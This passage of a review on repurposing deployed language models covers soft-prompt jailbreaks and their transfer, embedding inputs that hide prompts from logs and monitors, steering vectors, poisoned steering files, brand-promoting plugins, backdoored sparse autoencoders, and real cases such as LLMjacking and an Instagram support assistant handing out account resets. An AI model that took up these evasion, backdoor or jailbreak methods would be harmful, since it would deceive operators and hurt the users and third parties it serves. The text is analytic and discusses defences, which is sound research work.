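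An attacker who cannot get a model's weights might train a soft prompt on a surrogate model and use it on the target. Attacks developed on a surrogate often transfer when they use text, but such transfer failed in two earlier studies that used images to attack models that accept both pictures and text. To explain this, Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on data, such as pixels or words, which any model that accepts that kind of input can receive, from attacks on a model's representations, the numbers it computes internally. They hypothesize that attacks on data can transfer between models, but attacks on representations cannot unless the two models' representations happen to align.

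For example, suppose network A turns every input into two numbers, (a, b), and gives a as its score. Network B computes the same numbers but stores them in the opposite order, (b, a), and gives the second as its score. Both networks give every input the same score, so a change to the input that makes A's score wrong also makes B's wrong. But suppose an attacker adds 5 to the first number stored inside each network. A's score rises by 5, while B's stays the same because B's score is its second number.

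Gupta and colleagues prove the general case. Let z(x) be the list of H numbers by which the first network represents input x, and let w·z(x) be its score. The second network represents x by Q⁻¹z(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and uses Qᵀw in place of w. Its score is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹z(x)) = w·z(x)

which is the same for every x. If the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation, the first score changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). To see how much of the effect survives, let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most effective δ of a given size points along w, and the ratio of the second effect to the first is then

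R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. On average R is 0, and it is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its typical size is about √(2/πH). With H = 4,096, this is 1.2%, and the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is less than three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models may differ by more than a rotation, so the proof illustrates the hypothesis but does not establish it for real models. They first tested the hypothesis on ten image classifiers with the same design and training photographs but different random starting weights. Pixels altered to mislead one classifier misled the others about as often. Changes to the inner layers mostly failed on the others, though changes to the first layer occasionally worked.

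Researchers trained soft prompts to overcome refusals in eight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. A soft prompt only fits models with the same embedding dimension, so they sorted the models into three groups by dimension and tried each prompt on the others in its group. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how much they helped with a harmful request. When tried on other models, the prompts were "overwhelmingly ineffective" and mostly did not increase harmful output.

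The result was different for closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts trained on one version consistently worked on others, often just as well. They then gave pairs of models the same 100 texts and measured the cosine of the angle between their representations, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for models developed independently.

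A second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which texts have similar representations in each model, and doesn't change if one model's representations are rotated. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but some independent pairs scored almost as high, and others around 0.4. Some independent models may therefore arrange texts in much the same pattern along different axes, as assumed in the proof. However, the formula printed in the paper does not subtract the average representation, so a large component common to all texts could also produce a high score.

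Gupta and colleagues trained each soft prompt five times from different random starts, and the results varied widely even on the model under attack, which they say limits their conclusions. They did not test text attacks on the same eight models. They cite an earlier study for that comparison, and ran their own text-only attacks on 16 models that accept both pictures and text. A string of text trained on two of those models had success rates from 0% to 100% on the other 14, which shows that text attacks can transfer but are far from certain to succeed.

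The risk to a host depends on whether outsiders have access to a related model. If the host has fine-tuned a downloadable model, keeping the customised weights secret may give little protection, because an attacker could train the soft prompt on the public original. The experiment covers only light fine-tuning of one small model, so a soft prompt trained on the original might not work on a more heavily fine-tuned version.

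### Servers that accept embeddings

An outsider can use a soft prompt only if the service accepts embeddings as input. A text-only service converts every input into rows of its own embedding table, so the outsider can use only text attacks or a trigger that a supplier planted earlier.

Several programs for running language models accepted embeddings as input in 2025 and 2026. The open-source program vLLM takes them through its text-completion interface and, in later versions, inside chat messages, where they can be mixed with ordinary text. The operator has to switch the feature on. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes the same vLLM feature on Amazon's AI chips, for cases where another system has already produced the embeddings. The documentation for SGLang, another such program, lists input embeddings as an alternative to text, with no warning beside that option.

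NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, written for its NIM software, presents the feature as a privacy benefit, calling embeddings a "secure alternative" to text because a customer can convert confidential material before it reaches the server. Conversion also makes the prompt harder for the host's monitor to read. If a customer sends unaltered rows from the embedding table, the host can look them up and recover the words. This lookup would fail for a soft prompt, but also for embeddings that a privacy tool had deliberately transformed. Finding the word nearest to each vector is little help either. When Lester and colleagues did this for their learned prompts, they found the names of answer categories they had used as starting points, but little else they could interpret.

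Ordinary records can also be misleading. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, another of its serving products, the server ignores the text if a request contains both text and embeddings. An owner who logged only the text would have a record of something the model never processed. The page's example request consists of ten vectors of random numbers, which shows that the server does not require vectors to correspond to words. In NIM, the usage record may count the prompt as zero tokens.

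vLLM's developers do tell operators to enable the feature only for "trusted users", but the reason they give is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. Their page for vLLM 0.9.2 had no such warning, while the one for vLLM 0.13.0 did. In between, in November 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reported that malicious embeddings could crash vLLM and possibly run the attacker's code on the server. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the first repair only switched the feature off by default, and version 0.13.0 fixed the underlying fault. A further flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), let any authorised user crash the server by sending embeddings to certain models. vLLM's *Security* guide adds that a few hundred bytes of embedding data can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory.

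These warnings are about keeping the server running, and the fixes make it reject malformed data. A soft prompt is correctly formed data of the right shape, so an operator could install every fix and still be accepting soft prompts.

Companies install all of this software for themselves, and none of the documentation describes a public service that accepts embeddings from strangers. A repurposer is more likely to be someone with approved access, such as an employee or a business customer of a private server. IBM offered a related service on its watsonx platform, where it trained soft prompts for customers. *What's new for watsonx as a Service* (2025) announced in June 2025 that IBM would withdraw the option. Such a service gives the customer less secrecy because the host does the training.

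The design of the model also affects how much a soft prompt can do. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested a model built to stay under its developer's control, in which each token has the usual input embedding and 14 other vectors called value embeddings. A soft prompt that could set all 15 vectors left only 28% of the developer's steering. In a smaller test, a soft prompt that could set only the input embedding, with the model deriving the other 14 vectors from it, left 77%. A server that accepted only input embeddings for such a model would therefore give an attacker much less control. These figures may overstate the protection, because the attack that set all 15 vectors was still improving when the main test ended.

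### Willingness to answer and new tasks

Most of the attacks changed whether a model would answer. Schwinn and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues jailbroke models, making them respond to requests they had been trained to refuse. A jailbreak does not necessarily change the model's task. The pirate style and the fixed sentences in the work of Yang and colleagues changed how a model replied. The leaked system prompts came from text the model had already received.

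Lester and colleagues provide the best evidence that a soft prompt can give a frozen model a new task. Their T5 models had no earlier training on SuperGLUE's tasks, but with soft prompts, the largest performed them as well as a fine-tuned model. However, the researchers ran the model themselves and had no reason to hide what it was doing. Its answers were plain category names that anyone reading the output would have understood.

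To repurpose a deployed model without its monitor noticing, a soft prompt would have to make the model give correct answers to the new task in a form that looked like its normal work. The training formula allows this in principle, because the wanted answers yᵢ can be any text, including innocent-looking phrases with a hidden meaning. None of these studies trained such a prompt, measured how much accuracy it would lose, or tested whether a monitor could detect it. Si and colleagues did hide answers in translations, but only by adding examples to the model's training data.

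It is also unclear who would gain from the attack, since anyone who has the target's weights can run the model privately. The attack would be more useful against a host that had fine-tuned a public model on confidential material, such as a hospital's records. An outsider could train the prompt on the public version, then use it on the fine-tuned model, which contains information the public version lacks. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with 13 versions of one Llama model suggests that the prompt might still work on the fine-tuned model, but they tested only prompts that overcome refusals.

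## Experiments that change a language model's internal activations

A soft prompt changes the vectors a language model starts from, whereas steering changes the numbers it then computes while processing a request. The model's operator can steer it, and so can software the operator installs beside it, but a customer of an ordinary text service can't.

### How steering works

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, calculates something and adds the result to it. A vector that somebody adds halfway through therefore stays in the sum and reaches all the later layers. If h is the residual stream at one layer, steering replaces it with

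h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

A common way to find v uses two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as being in German or in English. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records h at the same layer each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h for the German texts) − (average h for the English texts)

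In an invented example, h has only two numbers. The later layers answer in German if the first number is above 2, and refuse if the second is above 2.5. Two German texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two English texts give (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which average (0, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (4, 0). A harmful request in English gives h = (1, 3), so the model refuses in English. Adding the steering vector with α = 0.5 gives (1, 3) + (2, 0) = (3, 3), so the model still refuses, but now in German.

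In a real model, h contains thousands of numbers, and a behaviour corresponds to a direction that mixes many of them. Two such directions may not be perpendicular, so a vector meant to change one behaviour can also affect another.

### Carrying a task without its examples

To repurpose a model, a vector would have to change the task the model performs, not just the language of its answer. Two studies in 2023 tested whether a vector could do this, using a model's ability to infer a task from worked examples in its prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model will continue with "light".

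In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave seven models examples of 18 simple tasks, including translation, forming plurals and naming capitals. They copied the activation h at the final arrow in a middle layer and called the copy a task vector. Then they gave the model a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced h at the arrow with the task vector. The original prompt had ended in an unrelated word, so the vector could not contain the new answer. The models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector or the examples, their accuracy was 10% to 20%.

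The model also usually followed the vector when the prompt contradicted it. When Hendel and colleagues gave examples of picking the last item in a list but inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector stood for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. A monitor who read only the prompts would have named the wrong task, although the answers would have revealed the actual one.

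Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry this information. They recorded the average output of each attention head (the units that move information between tokens) on prompts with correct examples. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. They measured how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to make a function vector.

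The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | New word alone, before → after adding the vector | Shuffled examples, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

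These figures count only words the model got right when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector replaces. The choice of heads mattered, because adding the plain average of h to GPT-J raised accuracy on a new word only to 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

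*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions instead of examples. Adding these vectors to the models' activations raised accuracy without any prompt for the task from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models do a task without examples.

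### What one vector can hold

Adding a vector can therefore change a model's task as well as its tone, but the vector only selects the task. Todd and colleagues found that the effect drops sharply when they add the vector in a late layer, which suggests that the layers after that point carry out the task. Petrov and colleagues found a similar limit for prefixes.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a stricter limit. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single worked example, made by blending all the examples in the original prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, a model that has one example, with input x₁ and answer y₁, predicts for a new input x

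prediction ∝ (x₁·x) y₁

The prediction is a multiple of y₁ for every x. Such a model cannot learn to swap (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the two answers point in different directions. Dong and colleagues predicted that single task vectors would fail on one-to-one mappings of this kind, and confirmed this in full-sized language models. Inserting several vectors into a prompt that also had a few examples improved results on a range of tasks.

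All of this evidence comes from short, simple tasks. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and left open whether the mechanism extends to tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. Most of the models are also small and old by current standards. A more capable model has more skills for a vector to select, but none of these experiments shows that one vector can select a long, complicated task.

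### Steering and examples as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain steering and worked examples with one formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (first posted in November 2025). Like Genewein and colleagues, they treat the prompt as evidence about what the model is expected to do. In their account, examples raise or lower a "belief", meaning the probability that the model should behave in a certain way. Steering changes the starting value of that probability, before any evidence.

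Let p be the probability that the model behaves in the target way, N the number of examples and α the steering strength. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γN^q

Here b is the model's tendency without steering or examples, and a, γ and q are constants fitted to each model and behaviour. In the fitted curves, q is below 1, so each further example counts for less. The two influences simply add up on this logarithmic scale. With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and q = ½, the formula gives:

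| Steering strength α | p after nine examples | Examples needed for p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36 |
| 1 | 27% | 16 |
| 2 | 73% | 4 |

Steering can therefore substitute for examples, and near the halfway point a small change in the steering or the number of examples changes the behaviour abruptly. A tester who uses only short prompts on a steered model could miss a behaviour that appears after a few more examples.

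In the main experiments, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say statements typical of a personality, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the personality. Across five personalities, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the model switch to answers that fitted the personality, with a correlation of 0.97.

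Another experiment comes closer to covert repurposing. The model had to sort financial sentences into "positive", "neutral" and "negative", but the examples in the prompt switched the meanings of the three labels. The switched labels work as an output mapping, although anyone who read the prompt would have seen the switch. Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula described this task similarly well.

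The formula describes averages, not individual answers, and covers only choices between two kinds of behaviour. It fails at high steering strengths, where the effect no longer grows steadily. In one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on some behaviours. Within its range, the formula's predictions correlate well with behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model literally calculates with probabilities in this way.

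### Poisoned steering data

Steering vectors are small files that people already share. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (June 2026), Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for popular models, and that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, can load a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. They showed that a shared vector can do its advertised job and also weaken a model's refusals.

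In their scenario, an attacker publishes pairs of texts, the vector calculated from them and a recommended strength. The attacker has replaced a few words in the texts, mostly with near-synonyms, such as "describe" for "write". In the two-number example, suppose the changes move the averages to (4, 1) and (0, 3). The vector is then (4, −2) instead of (4, 0). With α = 0.5, the harmful request gives (1, 3) + (2, −1) = (3, 2), and the model answers it in German.

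Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested four advertised behaviours (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on a Gemma and a Llama model. With the poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. On harmless requests, the advertised behaviour was about as frequent as with the clean vectors. The lower-case vector for Gemma barely worked even when clean, so a user who tried it would probably have rejected it.

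The usual precautions did not reveal the tampering. A user who recalculated the vector from the published texts would get exactly the same numbers, because the texts themselves had been altered. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful or manipulated entries, it flagged only 17 of the 960 altered texts.

A geometric defence worked much better. If r is a vector of length 1 in the direction that controls refusal, the user can remove that direction from a suspect vector:

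v_safe = v − (v·r) r

In the example, r is (0, 1), and (4, −2) becomes (4, 0) again. Removing the refusal direction from the vector eliminated on average 82% of the extra harmful answers and hardly affected the advertised behaviour. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew that the user would reject any vector too closely aligned with the refusal direction. Under a strict limit, this attacker kept only 3% of the original gain, though they tested this on just one combination of model and behaviour. The defence requires the user to know which behaviour to protect, so removing the refusal direction would not stop a vector that inserts advertising.

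### Plugins with a second purpose

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied advertising through steering plugins, which package a vector with the code that applies it. It first audited eight open-source libraries used to make, share or run these plugins. None checks a digital signature or a file's fingerprint, so a user cannot tell whether somebody has replaced a file. All eight let a plugin read the residual stream at any layer and change it by any amount. Four can run code hidden in the plugin's file as soon as the user loads it. None monitors what a plugin does while the model is running.

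Yan and colleagues then built a plugin that strengthens a model's refusals, as advertised, but also promotes a brand when a user asks a neutral question about products. They tested it with six brands, including Coca-Cola, Nike and Tesla. The table shows their results averaged over the brands.

| Model | Answers that mention the brand, without → with the plugin | Harmful requests refused, without → with |
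|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 81% | 74% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% → 94% | 84% → 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% → 81% | 16% → 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 75% | 96% → 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% → 77% | 92% → 96% |

An operator who tested only the refusals would have been satisfied with the plugin. The added task is hidden from both the operator and the users because a single answer that recommends Nike shoes looks normal. A monitor that counted brand names across many answers would detect the change.

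The paper's headline success rate of up to 97.8% is for Coca-Cola on Llama 3.1 8B, though its own results include a rate of 100% for Nike on the same model. Any mention of the brand counted as a success, and the unmodified models already mentioned the six brands in about a third of their answers. The average increase, from 33% to 82%, is therefore a better measure of the plugin's effect.

Yan and colleagues also describe a defence that suppresses unusual changes to the activations while the model runs. They report that it cut the attack's success rate by 80%, but give no breakdown by model or brand. An 80% cut from the average of 82% would leave 16%, half the rate for the unmodified models. Either the defence also suppresses ordinary mentions of a brand, or the figure comes from a brand that the unmodified models seldom mentioned.

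### Backdoored sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what a model's activations represent. An encoder converts the activation vector h into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and a decoder rebuilds h from the list. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a programming language. An operator can also run the autoencoder inside the model and turn features up or down. The rebuilt h then replaces the original, so whoever made the decoder influences everything the later layers compute.

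In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only the autoencoder's decoder, so that the model would add a harmless line printing "Hello World" to any program it wrote. They tested this on 139 programming problems, with the autoencoder at each layer in turn. At the median layer, the line appeared in 92% of answers from Gemma 3 4B and 88% from Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It never appeared with the original autoencoders. The encoder was unchanged, so anyone who inspected the features for a given activation would have seen no difference.

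Standard quality tests also often failed to detect the change. One common score measures how well the model still predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations. For Gemma and Llama, this score changed by at most about half a percentage point. For Qwen3, it fell by 1 to 16 points, which a careful user might have noticed.

A version meant to add the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and not 2023, was much less reliable. It worked almost perfectly at some early layers of Gemma, but at the median layer the model behaved as intended in both years for only 9% to 14% of problems. Another obstacle is that few operators would use Llama with the original autoencoder at the median layer to write code, because it solved only 20% of the problems that way, compared with 68% by itself.

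### Checking components before installing them

In these three studies, the attacker publishes a file that the operator installs, and never touches the operator's server. Provenance, a reliable record of who made a component and how, therefore matters as much as monitoring. Ahlers and colleagues recommend signed files with published fingerprints, which would stop a stranger from replacing a trusted file. If the publisher is the attacker, a signature doesn't help, and neither does recalculating a vector from texts the publisher has altered.

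An operator can avoid some of this risk by making the vector in-house. Aidakhmetov and colleagues needed only 20 pairs of texts for each vector, which one person could write in a day. Sparse autoencoders are harder to replace because good ones are scarce.

An operator who must use a component from outside can run the same requests with and without it and compare the answers. Ahlers and colleagues also suggest this, though they did not test it. The requests must cover more than the component's advertised function. Harmful requests would have exposed the poisoned vectors, and a few dozen questions about shopping would have exposed the plugin, if someone had thought to ask them. A backdoor that depends on a rare trigger could still go undetected.

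These checks protect the operator but don't help users or a regulator if the operator itself repurposes the model. Adding a steering vector changes neither the weights nor the system prompt, so an inspector who compares both with the approved versions will find no difference.

### Text that imitates a steering vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, suggests that steering could threaten even providers that accept only text, whose customers cannot access the activations. Akar took steering vectors for two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing harmful requests, and searched for short strings of text that would produce nearly the same activations when added to the end of a prompt. The search requires access to a model's internals, but using the resulting strings requires only the ability to send text.

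The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, with a separate string for each prompt.

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German (30 prompts) | 90% | 87% |
| Avoids stock refusal phrases (22 prompts) | 82% | 91% |
| Gives harmful content, according to a classifier (22 prompts) | 50% | 27% |

For German, the added text reproduced almost all of the vector's effect. On three other small models, it succeeded with 97% to 100% of prompts. For refusals, it removed the usual phrases, such as "I cannot help with that", but the models often still did not give a harmful answer. Without the added text, 5% to 14% of the harmful requests had already succeeded, depending on the model. The samples are small, and most runs used a single random starting point.

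The German result is less surprising than it looks, because anybody can ask a chatbot to answer in German. But it shows that keeping activations private is not enough alone to prevent customers from producing a behaviour, since they may be able to produce the same activations with ordinary words. This matters most for behaviours that a provider believes only steering can produce, and Akar did not test any of those.

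An outsider would also have to prepare the text on a surrogate model. Gupta and colleagues argued that attacks on internal representations rarely transfer between models, while attacks through text sometimes do, so converting a vector into text might help it transfer. In Akar's experiments, how well the text transferred depended on the behaviour it was meant to produce. A string that made Gemma 2 2B answer many prompts in German worked only 5% of the time on the larger Gemma 2 9B. When another language model rewrote the string as readable text partway through the search, the result worked on the larger model every time, perhaps because it simply asked for German. The strings meant to prevent refusals got harmful answers from larger models of the same family at most 25% of the time, and rewriting them did not help.

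## Repurposing observed in deployed systems

Most researchers in the experiments above attacked models they ran themselves. In cases reported from deployed systems since late 2025, people used much simpler methods, mainly ordinary sentences and stolen passwords. How they got access determined who paid for the model and what its owner could have seen.

### Company chatbots as free assistants

A company that uses a language model for customer-service chat pays for every answer, and anyone who can open the chat can make unrelated requests. The restaurant chain Chipotle has a chatbot called Pepper that takes food orders. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers noticed in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer complex coding questions and write Python programs. Chipotle launched Pepper in 2020 on a conversation system called Amelia, so someone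 had presumably added a newer language model since.

At first, users could only get answers through the chat window. Then a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how the window communicated with Chipotle's server and built a way for other software to send requests to the server directly. A second developer, Rob Dezendorf, built the connection into an open-source coding tool and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Users got a free coding assistant without needing an account, whereas a subscription to a commercial one such as Claude Code starts at $20 a month.

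Chipotle quickly changed its service so that the tool stopped working. By the time Gizmodo reported on it, the project had 824 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other programmers had made dozens of copies. Dezendorf's page explained how to do the same to other companies' chatbots, and named Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed, thought the affair had not meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs.

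The developers made little effort to deceive Chipotle. Python code stands out among food orders, and they publicized what they had done under their own names. Dezendorf hoped the company would be amused and propose a joint marketing campaign. Nothing in Gizmodo's account suggests that Chipotle found the coding in its own logs before the publicity.

Pepper could apparently be repurposed with little effort. In Prague in November 2026, Chema Alonso, a security researcher and vice president at the internet company Cloudflare, demonstrated that a chatbot instructed to stay on its subject can be repurposed too. Brejlová reports in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that an online comic shop's chatbot refused a plain request for programming help. When Alonso made the request part of a question about choosing a comic, the chatbot wrote a program in COBOL, an old business language, to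 draw a cat. Lei and colleagues had measured the same weakness in the laboratory.

Alonso then gave the chatbot an interface that other programs could use, and through it obtained a biscuit recipe, a short science fiction story and more code. This was a demonstration rather than an abuse that the shop had caught. Whether such attempts succeed depends on the model and the wording. Alonso's explanation was that companies look at the questions but not the answers. The answers are more revealing in this kind of repurposing, because COBOL in a reply looks suspicious even if the question mentions comics and seems innocent. With the wildlife charity's classifier, the inputs were more revealing than the outputs.

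### Stolen keys and open servers

Security researchers call the theft of access to someone else's language model "LLMjacking". The thief may find a server that its owner left open to the internet, or steal an API key, the password that software sends with each request so the provider knows whom to bill. Such theft isn't always repurposing, since someone who steals a key and writes e-mails with a general-purpose model may be using the model just as the key's owner does.

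*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case that the security company Symantec published in October 2026. Symantec's researchers set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. During the summer, the operators of an attack program mistook it for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. The instructions were to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, all work that few owners would have deployed a model to do. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The request also described about 74 software tools that the model could use.

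The operators expected some models to refuse, so their instructions, written in plain language, presented collecting passwords as routine programming work and gave the model a fictional character to play. A day later, Symantec's decoy received a second request, from another address, to decode a string of characters that contained a script for installing mining software. The decoy carried out neither request.

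If the server had been real, the operators would have deceived its owner, who would have paid for the computing. If they had used a stolen key, they would also have deceived the model's provider, whose records would have shown a paying customer. Markovic notes that the operators stay anonymous and avoid bans on their own accounts by working through strangers' accounts. They did not disguise the content, so an owner who kept and read the requests would have found a plan for a burglary. Symantec learned of the operation only because the operators had picked a decoy, so the case does not show how many real models they used.

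Another security company, Zenity, reports in *Proof Over Prediction* that attackers do use exposed models to run attack programs against real third parties without the model owners' knowledge. Other decoys give some idea of the scale. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one run by the company Pillar Security, and *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 run by the company Vectoral. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* covers one researcher's decoy, which an internet scanning service found within three hours.

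| Source | Period | Traffic | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 attack sessions | Several groups of attackers, including an operation that resold access |
| Markovic, on Symantec | Summer 2026 | Over 127,000 requests | Mostly searches for models, attempts with stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files |
| Kaspersky | One month | Over 113,000 requests | 23% aimed at finding or exploiting AI |
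| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses | About three quarters only took inventory, such as listing models or checking versions |

These totals reflect probing more than theft. In Lenhard's data, only about 6% of the addresses, or about 680, asked a model to generate anything. That is fewer than 50 per decoy in four weeks if each address tried only one decoy. One attacker can also use many addresses. Decoys have no legitimate users, so they give a clean sample of attackers, but they can't show how many companies have lost access to a real model. All the firms behind these figures sell security products, which gives them a reason to publish the largest number they have.

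Figures on cost are scarcer. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, reporting a warning from Google in November 2026, puts the possible bill for a business at $100,000 within minutes, though this is not a typical loss. Even so, the sum shows why thieves target language models and rarely bother with image classifiers, which cost little to run. They use the stolen access for their own work or to run proxy services that pass on other people's requests.

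A bill of that size also reveals the theft, though only afterwards. The owner of a self-hosted model isn't billed per request and may notice only a slower server and higher electricity costs.

### Permitted functions used for another end

In other cases, attackers used a function the chatbot already had, without needing a stolen key or an off-topic answer. Many support chatbots can e-mail a customer a copy of the conversation. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how researchers used this function to send phishing messages, e-mails meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. De Ceukelaire presented the work at DEF CON 34, a hackers' conference.

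In one case, the chatbot also accepted messages by e-mail but did not properly check who had sent them. The researchers wrote to it in the victim's name, and its reply delivered their text to the victim. Checking the sender would not have shown the victim that someone outside the company had written the text, because the e-mail really did come from the company's support address. In the company's records, it would have looked like an ordinary message to a customer.

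These flaws are known because the researchers looked for them and reported them. Companies paid over $50,000 in rewards for the findings presented in the talk, which the researchers made in a few weekends without automated scanning tools. The write-up contains no evidence that criminals had used the same methods, but such evidence would be hard to find because the victims would have seen genuine company e-mail.

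Some of the researchers' other attacks targeted human reviewers. An e-mail can contain two versions of its text, and in one example the employee who had to approve the chatbot's action saw a harmless version while the chatbot processed the other. A person can therefore read the record carefully and still not know what the model received, as is also the case on some servers that accept embeddings.

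Criminals exploited a permitted function on a much larger scale at Instagram. In March 2026 its owner, Meta, announced an AI support assistant, available to all accounts, that could reset passwords. On 1 June, 404 Media reported in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that hackers had taken over other people's accounts by asking the assistant, in a few short, polite sentences, to link the accounts to new e-mail addresses. Meta stated in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "worked properly" but that a fault in separate code caused the system to send password reset links to the hackers without checking whether the addresses belonged to the accounts.

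The thieves deceived Meta, the account holders and any followers who believed the posts that came next. The conversations would have looked ordinary, because customers who have lost access to an old mailbox make the same request. To tell a thief from a customer, a monitor would have had to compare the email address in the conversation with the one in the account's records, which is the check that failed. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to the wildlife charity's log, and it required no optimisation.

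Meta told Maine's attorney general that the Instagram breach began on 17 April and that the company discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, citing 404 Media, notes that people on the messaging service Telegram may have been discussing the flaw since March. The weekend Meta discovered the breach, hackers put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force, and a video of the method spread on Telegram, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Other hackers had a reason to keep quiet, because short account names can be resold. The group behind the video valued the names taken this way at more than half a million dollars.

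The counts of victims differ. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, from internal Meta documents, that about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which hackers entered 20,000 and renamed more than 3,500. Meta's figure for Maine was 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that this is an upper limit, because the real owners may have made some of the resets. The rest of the 34,000 were probably accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, so hackers could request a reset but could not get in.

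Meta switched off the tool on the day of the discovery and cancelled the reset links it had issued. Meta kept its other AI support products running, according to documents Isaac and Tan saw. The company credits its automated support with a 30% rise in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts the year before.

People disagree about how to classify this incident. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought it hardly counted as prompt injection, and criticised Meta for letting a chatbot complete an account takeover in one step. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes it as a malfunction in the chatbot's security logic. Meta denies that the AI was at fault. The assistant was not repurposed under the definition used for the charity's classifier,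 because resetting passwords was its job. Counts of repurposing based on incident databases therefore depend heavily on how the entries are worded.

### Why optimised attacks are missing from the record

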